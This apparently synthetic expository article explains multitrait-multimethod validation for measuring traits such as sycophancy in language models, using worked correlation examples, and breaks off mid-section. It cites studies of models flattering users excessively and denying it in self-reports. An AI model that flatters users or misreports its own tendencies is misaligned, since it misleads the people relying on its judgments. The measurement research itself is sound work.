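# Multitrait-multimethod validation of psychological constructs in language models

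## What the method asks and the measures it compares

Multitrait-multimethod validation is a procedure from psychology for checking whether a test measures the property it is named after. A researcher picks several properties, measures each one in several different ways on the same group of subjects, and checks which results correlate. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed it for tests of people. Researchers now also use it with language models, to which they attribute properties such as sycophancy, caution and wellbeing. They have several very different ways of measuring these properties.

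Sycophancy covers both excessive agreement with users and excessive flattery of them, but this paragraph considers only flattery. Suppose a model answers "no" to a questionnaire item about whether it flatters users, but calls a weak argument brilliant when given one. Suppose also that a researcher has found a pattern in the model's internal activity, a "sycophancy probe", whose reading rises whenever the model produces such a reply. Which measures sycophancy: the questionnaire answer, the reply or the probe reading?

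Flattering replies are easy to find, but one such reply does not show how often a model flatters across subjects. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave models meaningless but deep-sounding sentences, such as "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that this one had "a poetic, contemplative quality". The same model gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions. A researcher whose behavioral measure of flattery covered only chemistry would have concluded that the model hardly flatters at all.

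### Constructs and why one measure is not enough

Sycophancy is a construct, a property that researchers infer from measures because nobody can observe it directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains why tests of constructs are hard to validate. An employer who uses a block-moving test to predict job performance can later check the predictions against actual performance, but a psychologist who claims to measure anxiety has no equivalent standard. A psychiatrist's rating doesn't settle the matter, because it also relies on a sample of the patient's conduct. In one of the paper's examples, a patient is rated "rigid" partly for straightening a desk blotter, which is not obviously better evidence than the test. Checking a new test against an older one raises the same question about the older one. Repeating the test does not help either, since a test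 can consistently measure the wrong thing.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Since no single piece of evidence is decisive, Cronbach and Meehl wanted many imperfect ones, and much of what they had in mind was correlations. A correlation, written r, summarizes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same subjects. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise together in perfect proportion). For scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ:

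r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose five models flatter in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of test conversations, and rate themselves 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 for flattery on a five-point scale. The correlation between the two measures is 0.80. It would still be 0.80 if every self-rating were halved, because a correlation depends only on how the models differ from one another, not on the overall level of their scores. The questionnaire given to the model that denied flattering anyone might therefore still be a decent measure, provided that models which flatter less rate themselves even lower. Checking this requires results from more than one model.

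Cronbach and Meehl worked through a hypothetical test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together these results make the ambition interpretation much less plausible, and the near-zero correlations matter as much to that conclusion as the high ones.

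### Several traits and several methods at once

Campbell and Fiske turned this reasoning into a study design. They observed that every test is a "trait-method unit". The trait is the construct the test is meant to capture, and the method is the way of measuring it, such as a questionnaire or an interview. Both affect the score. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study by E. L. Thorndike in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. Thorndike thought this absurdly high and concluded that the raters' general impression of each teacher had influenced all their ratings.

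A correlation inflated by a shared method can still look plausible. In another study they discuss, interviews with 57 people measured attitudes toward fathers and toward bosses, and the two correlated 0.64, as expected if people have a general attitude toward authority. But the study also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. When one score came from the interview and the other from the checklist, the correlation between father and boss fell to 0.19 in one pairing and 0.08 in the other. The interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss correlated −0.10. The checklist was not very reliable, so noise probably explains part of the drop, but much of the 0.64 seems to have come from using the interview to measure both attitudes.

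The method requires convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods that measure the same trait, and discriminant validity, which is separation between measures of different traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both requirements to tests of what models can do, where measures of one construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than measures of separate constructs do.

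It takes at least two traits and two methods to check this. With one trait and two methods, a disappointing correlation leaves too much open; as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. An encouraging correlation is ambiguous too, since the methods may share some defect. Suppose instead that a researcher measures both sycophancy and caution, each by questionnaire and by behavioral test. If the sycophancy questionnaire correlates 0.7 with the caution questionnaire and only 0.2 with the sycophancy test, then it is probably measuring how models fill in questionnaires. (Campbell and Fiske arranged all such correlations in one table, the matrix of their title, and gave criteria for reading it.)

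The methods also have to differ substantially. For Campbell and Fiske, agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, meaning that the scores are not mostly random error, and only agreement between very different methods shows validity. They treated this distinction as a matter of degree, and studies of language models vary in how different their methods are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but both measures in it are questionnaires: a new one for language models and the BFI-44, a standard human personality inventory. Agreement between those two would be fairly weak evidence of validity. The same study also makes a harder comparison, between questionnaire scores and ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioral prompts, and the gap in its title is between these two measures.

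### The four methods

Researchers can study a language model with four methods: behavioral tests, self-report, probes that read its internal activity, and steering that changes that activity. Probes and steering require access to the model's internals. Psychologists in 1959 could use the first two methods with people.

A behavioral test puts the model in a situation and scores what it does. In the flattery test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the score is the praise in the reply minus the praise that the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, with negative results counted as zero. Warm congratulations for solving a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer but not for a five-year-old. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flattered in 15.1% of responses and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. Behavioral tests are the closest of the four to what users receive, but one output can have several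 causes. If a user writes that 7 + 5 is 12 and the model agrees, the reply looks the same whether the model worked out the sum or echoed the user.

Self-report means asking the model about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models two human questionnaires, one on personality and one on self-regulation. An item on flattery might read "I praise people more than their work deserves." Self-report takes little effort, and in principle one answer could sum up a tendency across thousands of situations that no tester has built, though it may not do so in practice. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes models that endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Sycophancy is especially hard to measure this way because it can distort the answer. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation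 of LLMs* (2026) points out that a sycophantic model may endorse whatever policy the prompt presents, so its self-report would reflect the prompt rather than a stable property of the model.

A probe skips the answer and looks inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, collected activations for replies that praised the user and for replies that did not, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

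w = (mean activations with praise) − (mean activations without praise)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. The score of a new reply with activations h is the dot product h · w, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. With only two activations, group averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give w = (2, 0). A reply at (2.5, 4) would then score 5, and one at (1, 4) would score 2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

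Probes can pick up differences that are hard to see in the output. The same recipe separated sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's false claim) from genuine agreement (with a true one) almost perfectly in the middle layers of the model Qwen3-30B. In earlier layers it mostly separated agreement from disagreement, so a "sycophancy probe" built there would have detected agreement of any kind. Even the middle-layer result is open to doubt, because the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the answer is true, and the paper leaves open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. The praise probe was built without separating deserved from undeserved praise, so its reading should also rise when the model congratulates the five-year-old. The behavioral test does not count that reply as flattery, so the two measures use slightly different definitions.

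In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the same kind of direction, w, to the activations while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αw, and observes how the output changes. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the praise direction to Qwen3-30B, the rate of praise rose sharply while the rates of both kinds of agreement barely changed. Steering is the only one of the four methods that intervenes rather than recording correlations. This matters on the strict view of validity that Lin takes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, which holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the subject and changes in it cause changes in the score. Steering comes closest to testing the second condition.

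Steering only comes close to this, because the researcher has to assume that the direction represents the attribute. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with directions built from personality descriptions, some of risk-taking people and some of broader profiles. The models' questionnaire answers shifted toward risk clearly more than they did with random directions in 31 of 40 combinations of model, direction and questionnaire. By that standard, their choices in gambling tasks shifted toward risk in none of 40 combinations. A researcher who checked only the questionnaires would have concluded that the directions represented the models' appetite for risk.

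### Which models, and what "trait" means for them

Many of these studies compare two versions of the same model. A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing. An instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Han and colleagues gave their questionnaires to six such pairs. The instruct versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness and one lower on neuroticism, and for most traits their answers varied less from one run to the next. These results show that assistant training changes questionnaire answers, not that it gives models a calmer, more open personality. Han and colleagues ran their behavioral tasks only on instruct models, so the data can't show whether behavior changed as well.

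In a multitrait-multimethod study, "trait" is a label for a row or column of a table and does not imply that a model has a mind or a personality. Campbell and Fiske used the word flexibly even for people, since a habit of agreeing with every item could be a nuisance to one tester and the trait of interest to another. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and explicitly does not claim a psychological state behind them. Lin is more demanding, arguing that a scale that works for people does not stay valid just because a model can produce plausible answers to it. In a human, for example, "I worry about the future" presupposes a lasting self that threats can harm.

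The definition from Ye and colleagues is probably a little too limited for comparing all four methods. It covers patterns in responses, which do not include activations. We would also have no reason to expect a probe to agree with a questionnaire unless something in the model could influence both. This shared influence does not have to resemble a human trait, and could be a learned habit of praising the user.

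## Laying out the matrix and reading it

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between every pair of measures in a study, with measures that share a method grouped together. The layout is the same for people and language models, so it is easiest to start with a matrix that Campbell and Fiske published in 1959.

The data come from an assessment of 124 men in their first year of training as clinical psychologists. Each man rated himself on 22 traits. Three teammates who had lived with him for six days also rated him, and the median of their ratings became his teammate score. The assessment staff supplied a third set of ratings. The full matrix has 2,145 correlations, so the table below shows only three traits and omits the staff ratings.

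| | Teammates: assertive | Teammates: cheerful | Teammates: serious | Self: assertive | Self: cheerful | Self: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates: assertive | (0.82) | | | | | |
| Teammates: cheerful | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | |
| Teammates: serious | −0.15 | −0.19 | (0.70) | | | |
| Self: assertive | **0.46** | 0.36 | −0.15 | | | |
| Self: cheerful | 0.09 | **0.24** | −0.25 | 0.23 | | |
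| Self: serious | −0.04 | −0.11 | **0.31** | −0.05 | −0.12 | |

The table contains four kinds of number:

- Reliabilities (the share of each score's variance that is not random error), in parentheses on the main diagonal. An ordinary correlation table would have 1s here, because any score correlates perfectly with itself. (The original study gave no reliabilities for the self-ratings.)
- Correlations for the same trait across different methods, in bold. Campbell and Fiske called these the validity diagonal.
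- Correlations for different traits within the same method. These form a triangle under each set of reliabilities, and their technical name is "heterotrait-monomethod".
- Correlations for different traits across different methods, or "heterotrait-heteromethod". They lie on either side of the bold diagonal, and the two sides need not match. Men whose teammates found them cheerful tended to rate themselves assertive (0.36), but men whose teammates found them assertive hardly rated themselves more cheerful than others did (0.09).

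With t traits and m methods, the matrix has t·m(m − 1)/2 correlations for the same trait across methods (in bold), m·t(t − 1)/2 for different traits within a method, and t(t − 1)·m(m − 1)/2 for different traits across methods. For three traits and three methods, the counts are 9, 9 and 18.

### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading such a table:

1. Correlations for the same trait across methods should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to make further study of validity worthwhile.
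2. Each of these correlations should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more highly with a different method's measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits that use its own method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another in every triangle, both within methods and across them.

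Criterion 1 concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity.

Teammates' ratings and self-ratings of assertiveness correlate at 0.46, higher than every other correlation in that row and column, including the 0.37 between assertiveness and cheerfulness in the teammates' ratings. Seriousness also passes this test. Cheerfulness fails because its two ratings correlate at 0.24, lower than the 0.36 between teammates' ratings of cheerfulness and self-ratings of assertiveness. The table meets criterion 4, since assertiveness and cheerfulness correlate positively with each other and negatively with seriousness in all four triangles.

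These numbers are modest, but Campbell and Fiske considered the full set of ratings typical of the best validity personality ratings could then offer. Most of the other matrices they collected were worse. They found that measures usually failed criterion 3, because two traits measured the same way tended to correlate more than one trait measured in two ways. Almost forty years later, Fiske doubted in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)* (1997) that published matrices had improved much.

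### An invented example with three traits

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher scores 60 language models on sycophancy (S), caution (C) and risk-taking (R), measuring each trait with a behavioral test, a self-report questionnaire and a probe. Caution here means adding warnings and caveats to answers, and risk-taking means choosing a gamble over a sure payoff, so the two are not opposites by definition.

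| | S behavior | C behavior | R behavior | S self-report | C self-report | R self-report | S probe | C probe | R probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S behavior | (0.80) | | | | | | | | |
| C behavior | 0.26 | (0.78) | | | | | | | |
| R behavior | 0.20 | 0.12 | (0.75) | | | | | | |
| S self-report | **0.36** | 0.22 | 0.15 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| C self-report | 0.25 | **0.34** | 0.08 | 0.62 | (0.88) | | | | |
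| R self-report | 0.17 | 0.10 | **0.38** | 0.58 | 0.55 | (0.91) | | | |
| S probe | **0.45** | 0.20 | 0.14 | **0.32** | 0.21 | 0.13 | (0.85) | | |
| C probe | 0.23 | **0.42** | 0.09 | 0.19 | **0.30** | 0.06 | 0.28 | (0.83) | |
| R probe | 0.16 | 0.07 | **0.40** | 0.12 | 0.05 | **0.33** | 0.22 | 0.15 | (0.86) |

The same-trait correlations across methods run from 0.30 to 0.45. With 60 models, any correlation above about 0.25 differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, so all nine meet the significance requirement of criterion 1. The criterion also requires them to be large enough, which is a matter of judgment. They are close to the 0.24 to 0.46 in the ratings of the trainee psychologists, so criterion 1 is met.

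The data also meet criterion 2. Correlations that share neither trait nor method run from 0.05 to 0.25, so even the highest is below the lowest same-trait value. This result covers only the traits in the table. As Campbell and Fiske pointed out, nobody can show that a measure is distinct from every other trait. They thought it would probably be easy to tell social poise from aesthetic interests, but a measure of poise should also be distinct from leadership. Similarly, a sycophancy measure that is distinct from risk-taking might still measure politeness.

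Criterion 3 must be checked for each measure. The behavioral measure of sycophancy passes because it correlates more strongly with the other two sycophancy measures (0.36 and 0.45) than with the behavioral measures of caution and risk-taking (0.26 and 0.20). The other behavioral measures and all three probes also pass. The self-report measure of sycophancy fails because it correlates 0.62 with self-reported caution, but only 0.36 with sycophantic behavior and 0.32 with the sycophancy probe. Self-reported caution and risk-taking fail in the same way, since all the correlations among self-report measures lie between 0.55 and 0.62.

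Models that say they add warnings also tend to say they would take the gamble, although the two are only weakly correlated in the behavioral tests (0.12). Much of what the questionnaires measure must therefore be something they have in common, such as a tendency to agree with items. Fiske wrote that correlations between two constructs measured by a single method "seem useless". The questionnaires still contain some information about each trait, because their correlations with behavior and probes are at least 0.30 for the same trait and at most 0.25 for different traits.

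The data meet criterion 4, but it is a weak requirement. In all nine triangles, sycophancy and caution have the highest correlation and caution and risk-taking the lowest. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) restate the criteria in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* and measure how similar the pattern is across methods with a profile-similarity index. To calculate it, a researcher lists the correlations among traits within each of two methods, in the same order, and correlates the two lists. Between behavior (0.26, 0.20, 0.12) and self-report (0.62, 0.58, 0.55), the index is 0.99. A high value is easy to get with three traits, because each list has only three numbers. The index also ignores that the self-report correlations are about three times as large. Marsh and colleagues therefore add a fifth guideline, that the average correlation among traits should be similar within each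 method. The data fail it, because the average is 0.19 for behavior and 0.58 for self-report.

### Why low correlations everywhere are not discriminant validity

A low correlation between different traits is evidence of discrimination only if each measure also correlates with another measure of the same trait. If the researcher replaced the questionnaire scores with random numbers, the high correlations within self-report would disappear, and "sycophancy" would no longer correlate with "caution", but the scores wouldn't measure either trait.

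In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, Kelley and Krey measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Across the two methods, the same-trait correlations were 0.13, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16, and the different-trait correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.16. Campbell and Fiske called this result "almost total invalidity" and did not treat the low different-trait correlations as evidence that the measures distinguished the traits.

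*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong et al., 2026) reports even lower agreement between methods. The study inferred psychological profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, so it measured the users' texts rather than a language model's traits. One method matched the words of each post against dictionaries of emotional and social vocabulary. The other had GPT-4o pick out revealing phrases and interpret them. GPT-4o then answered questionnaires as if it were the post's author, once from each set of features, which gave every post two scores on each of 26 scales. The two scores for the same scale correlated 0.06 on average, ranging from 0.01 to 0.12. Correlations between different scales were similarly low.

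Harry and colleagues take the low different-scale correlations as a sign that neither method systematically confuses distinct constructs, and attribute the low same-scale correlations to differences in calibration. The calibration explanation seems too generous, since differences in the level or spread of scores do not affect a correlation. Using the same model to fill in both sets of questionnaires should also have raised agreement, if anything. With 5,001 posts, a correlation of 0.06 is roughly four standard errors above zero, so it would pass the significance test in criterion 1 but fail the requirement to be large enough.

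Their main counterargument is that the two methods agree well about whole profiles. For each post, they correlated the 26 scores from one method with the 26 from the other, and the average correlation was 0.71. But this correlation can be high because some scales get high scores for nearly everyone. Four of the paper's example profiles list both benevolence and willingness to gamble. In all four, benevolence is between 4.5 and 5.9, and willingness to gamble is between 1.4 and 2.4. If both methods rate almost every author as kind and unwilling to gamble, any post's two profiles will look alike, even if neither method distinguishes kinder authors from less kind ones.

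Both methods scored posts in a personal finance forum higher on achievement and security than posts in a general forum, as Harry and colleagues had predicted. Averages over many posts may therefore be meaningful even though the two methods barely agree about individual posts.

### The limits of reading by eye

None of the criteria has a numerical cutoff. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, report that early critics objected to this because it left researchers to judge how well a matrix met the criteria. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, found that methodologists still disagreed about whether discriminant validity is a matter of degree or a yes-or-no property. They define measures as having discriminant validity when the correlation between them is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs, and they deliberately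 set no cutoff. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, compares reading a matrix to a doctor reading an X-ray and accepts that researchers can legitimately reach different conclusions.

The choice of rule can change the conclusion. In the invented example, same-trait correlations across methods average 0.37 and different-trait ones average 0.15. The gap of 0.22 satisfies criterion 2 but falls short of the 0.40 gap that Serapio-García and colleagues required for personality questionnaires given to language models.

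Adding traits also makes it harder to meet the criteria without exception. Criterion 2 compares each same-trait correlation with four others when there are three traits, and with 42 others when there are 22, as in the ratings of trainee psychologists. Even assertiveness, one of the best traits in those ratings, had an exception, because self-rated assertiveness correlated 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness and 0.46 with their ratings of assertiveness. Campbell and Fiske therefore counted exceptions and tested whether there were fewer than expected by chance. By that test, 13 of the 22 traits showed validity for every pair of rating sources. They admitted that the test was crude, since it treats the 42 comparisons as independent when they probably are not.

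Some exceptions are just sampling error. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n cases is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

For the cheerfulness ratings, with r = 0.24 and n = 124, this gives an interval from 0.07 to 0.40. The correlation of 0.36 that exceeded it lies inside that range, so cheerfulness may have failed by chance. Studies of language models often have far fewer cases. A correlation of 0.30 has an interval from 0.05 to 0.51 with 60 models, and from −0.11 to 0.62 with 25. If the invented study had found the same correlations with 25 models, only three of the nine same-trait values would have differed significantly from zero.

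Researchers can test whether two correlations differ rather than compare them by eye. Marsh and colleagues did this with data from 18,047 school students, using latent-variable models and treating school subjects as the "methods". Students' confidence in math correlated 0.51 with their confidence in physics and 0.35 with their interest in the external rewards of math. The difference of 0.16 had a standard error of 0.015, so it was too large to attribute plausibly to chance. Averaged over all traits and subjects, however, correlations between the same trait in different subjects exceeded those between different traits in the same subject by only 0.04. A large sample can show that a difference this small exists, but researchers still have to judge whether it is big enough to matter.

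Unequal reliabilities also distort the comparisons. Suppose the behavioral test of sycophancy in the invented example had been much shorter, with a reliability of 0.50 instead of 0.80. Its correlation with self-reported sycophancy would drop from 0.36 to about 0.28, while the correlation between self-reported sycophancy and caution would stay at 0.62. The questionnaire would look even more dominated by its method, even though it had not changed. Correcting for unreliability helps with this. Noise can also make a measure look better than it is. Rönkkö and Cho warn that noise lowers the correlation between two scales and so can hide that they measure nearly the same thing.

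Finally, the methods may not be independent. In the study of trainee psychologists, the staff had seen the self-ratings and the teammates' ratings before making their own. Staff and teammates agreed best, with a correlation of 0.71 for assertiveness, but Campbell and Fiske gave most weight to the agreement between teammates' ratings and self-ratings, where neither side had seen the other's answers. They thought a matrix could still be informative when methods overlap. If the overlap affects all traits equally, it raises every correlation between the two methods, and the researcher can check whether the same-trait correlations are still higher than the others.

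That check does not work if the overlap is specific to one trait. Schmitt and Stults list equal effects on all traits among the criteria's hidden assumptions, and this assumption is easy to violate with language models. A researcher might build the sycophancy probe from replies that an automated grader had labeled sycophantic, then use the same grader to score the behavioral test. If the grader mistakes warmth for sycophancy, both measures will contain that error. The correlation between them will rise while the correlations with caution and risk-taking may hardly change, so the matrix will make the sycophancy measures look more valid than they are.

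## Choosing the cases and creating differences between them

Each correlation in the matrix is computed across a set of cases, the units that a researcher scores on every measure. People naturally differ from one another, but a language model that gives the same answer every time yields only one distinct score per measure, which isn't enough to compute a correlation. The formula for r uses each score's difference from the average, so it comes to 0/0 if all the scores are equal.

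In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), models took psychological tests while playing many different people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same scores on two tests of cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it) whichever person it played, so the 13 correlations involving those tests could not be estimated.

Small differences cause trouble too. Suppose a behavioral test of sycophancy correlates 0.60 with a probe across a varied set of models. The researcher repeats the study with models whose developers have all trained flattery down, and the standard deviation of the behavioral scores shrinks to 0.4 of its former size. Even if the probe relates to behavior exactly as before, the correlation falls to

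r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

where u is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. With r = 0.60 and u = 0.4, r′ is 0.24/√0.698, or about 0.29.

The reason is that behavior originally accounts for r², or 36%, of the variance in the probe readings, and the other 64% is unrelated to it. Narrowing the spread cuts the behavior-related variance to 0.36 × 0.4² = 0.058 but leaves the unrelated variance at 0.64. Behavior then accounts for only about 8% of the remaining variance, so the correlation falls to roughly 0.29. Psychologists call this range restriction. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, and that the behavioral scores themselves were what was narrowed.

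Conversely, adding models trained to flatter heavily could double the original spread of scores, which would raise the correlation from 0.60 to 0.83. Each figure is correct for its own set of cases, so a study should also report the spread of its scores.

### Five kinds of case

Different models are the nearest equivalent to different people. A correlation across them means that models that score higher on one measure tend to score higher on the other, which is useful to someone choosing between models. It does not show that the measures vary together within any one model, or that the models differ in the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that differences between 56 models on a personality questionnaire mostly reflected response bias, whereas differences between people mostly reflected traits. Two questionnaires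 could therefore agree across models because the same bias affects both. However, Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, still found individual differences between ten models after separating response bias and noise from their ratings of over 100,000 words.

Checkpoints are copies of one model saved at successive points in training. They share an architecture, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between models, and a correlation across them means that two measures changed together during training. But if a model becomes both more fluent and more flattering as it trains, a probe that actually measures fluency will correlate with flattery. Correlating the changes between successive checkpoints, instead of the scores themselves, removes the effect of a steady shared drift but not of a sudden shared jump. A base model and its instruct version are too few, because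 any two cases that differ on both measures give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

Fine-tuning lets the researcher set the differences between cases. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent chose between products of one kind, such as condos, by weighing five attributes, such as ceiling height. The weights were random numbers between −100 and 100 and never appeared in the training data. After training, the weights behind the models' own choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and these reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Reports from the untuned models correlated 0.10 and −0.01 with those same weights.

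The cases here are 500 attribute weights within each model, but the same logic applies to separately tuned models. Because the weights were random, common sense about condos can't explain the agreement. Such a correlation cannot show that self-reports also track tendencies that arose in ordinary training. Fine-tuning may instill a behavior and a matching self-description separately, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues raise about earlier work on models tuned to seek risk.

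Persona-prompted copies require far fewer resources. The researcher puts a description of a person before each test and treats each description as a case. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the description is a real person's answers to another questionnaire. A correlation across personas means that the model applies a description consistently from one measure to the next. It reveals little about how the model behaves without a persona. Even with personas, consistency may be limited to self-reports. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that personas made self-reports more stable but did not make behavior match them.

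Finally, a researcher can keep one model and vary the conversation. A correlation across conversations means that the two measures tend to be high in the same conversations. This matters to anyone monitoring a deployed model, but it cannot show whether the model is more sycophantic than its competitors.

How much conversations differ depends on the trait. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the models gave. Someone using prompts as cases would therefore have had almost no variation in the number of ideas to correlate with another measure. Repeated runs of the same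 prompt explained another 34% of that variance, but this random variation is useful only if both measures come from the same run. Both measures can be taken in one conversation, but the model's first answer is then in its context when it gives the second.

### Agreement across models and within them

Choosing models rather than conversations as the cases can reverse a result. In this invented example, three models each have three conversations, and each conversation has a behavioral flattery score and a self-rating. The two right-hand columns show alternative sets of self-ratings.

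| | Flattery in three conversations | Self-ratings, set 1 | Self-ratings, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Model B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Model C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |

In set 1, the models' averages on the two measures correlate perfectly (r = 1), but the correlation within every model is −1. This could happen if a system prompt calling for candor made a model flatter less and admit to flattery more. In set 2, the measures correlate perfectly within each model, but the correlation between the averages is −1. Perhaps the developer of model C trained it to deny flattering anyone, which lowered all its self-ratings, though they still rose and fell with its behavior.

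Pooling the nine conversations gives 0.80 for set 1 and −0.80 for set 2, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the differences between models. To avoid mixing the two levels, a researcher can split each score into the model's average and the conversation's difference from that average, then analyze the parts separately. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* does this as a check on its main analysis, which calculates a correlation within each of 11 models, across about 54 combinations of settings and prompts. When the questionnaire and task shared a conversation, the correlation averaged 0.25, but it was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average describes neither model well.

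In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), models simulating people got the direction of published relations between workplace conditions and psychological states right 84.3% of the time, but consistently failed to reproduce how strongly those states correlate within one person over time.

### Models from the same family

Models from one family often share training data, architecture and sometimes weights, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing a model's origin, found that models of one lineage resembled each other more than unrelated models did, even after a correction for shared vocabulary. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) warns that a correlation across models could come entirely from differences between families. For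 example, if one developer's models all flatter a lot and happen to score high on a faulty probe, the probe will look valid.

Linguists have the same problem with human languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examined whether the position of a language's affixes correlates with its use of prepositions or postpositions. The correlation across language families was positive, with a 95% credible interval from 0.49 to 0.86, but the same model left it uncertain whether the relation also held within families.

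A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 60 models in the earlier invented matrix came from six families of ten, and differences between families made up 60% of the variance in every measure. For two measures with no real relation, the correlation would bounce around by chance about as much as it would with this many independent models:

n / [1 + (m − 1)·p₁·p₂] = 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 14

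Here n is the number of models, m is the number per family, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of variance between families. With 14 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to differ significantly from zero. The highest of the nine same-trait correlations in that matrix is 0.45, so none of them reaches that threshold.

One remedy is to resample whole families, as *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) did with 16 families of datasets. With language models, the researcher randomly draws as many families as the study has, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a family is drawn, all its models are included. The researcher then recalculates the correlation, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling individual models would make the interval too narrow, because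 nearly every sample would still contain most of the families.

The method needs a fair number of families. The same study had only six families of algorithms, too few for reliable resampling, so it left out one family at a time instead. The researcher with 60 models would have to do the same. If dropping one family removes most of the correlation, the result mainly reflects that family.

Model families are not always easy to identify from the outside. PhyloLM estimates how closely models are related from their outputs alone, treating each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a reply as the gene's variant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran this method on 30 models. Grouping by family also does not account for size. Larger models often do better at many things, so two unrelated measures may both rise with size.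 *A Systematic Comparison* therefore removes what parameter count predicts from both measures before correlating the remainders.

### Two questionnaires and 1,250 prompts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, were the first to apply the matrix to language models on a large scale. They tested 18 models and built a separate matrix for each. The cases in each matrix were the same model prompted with different personas, so model family did not affect the correlations.

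The traits were the Big Five of personality psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Both methods were questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). Each prompt combined one of 50 short biographies, one of five phrases introducing the item and one of five wordings of the answer scale, giving 1,250 combinations. One biography, for example, describes someone who likes gardening, photography, travel and baking pies. The researchers used every combination with both questionnaires, so each combination had two scores on every trait. They presented each item separately, so the prompt never included the model's earlier answers.

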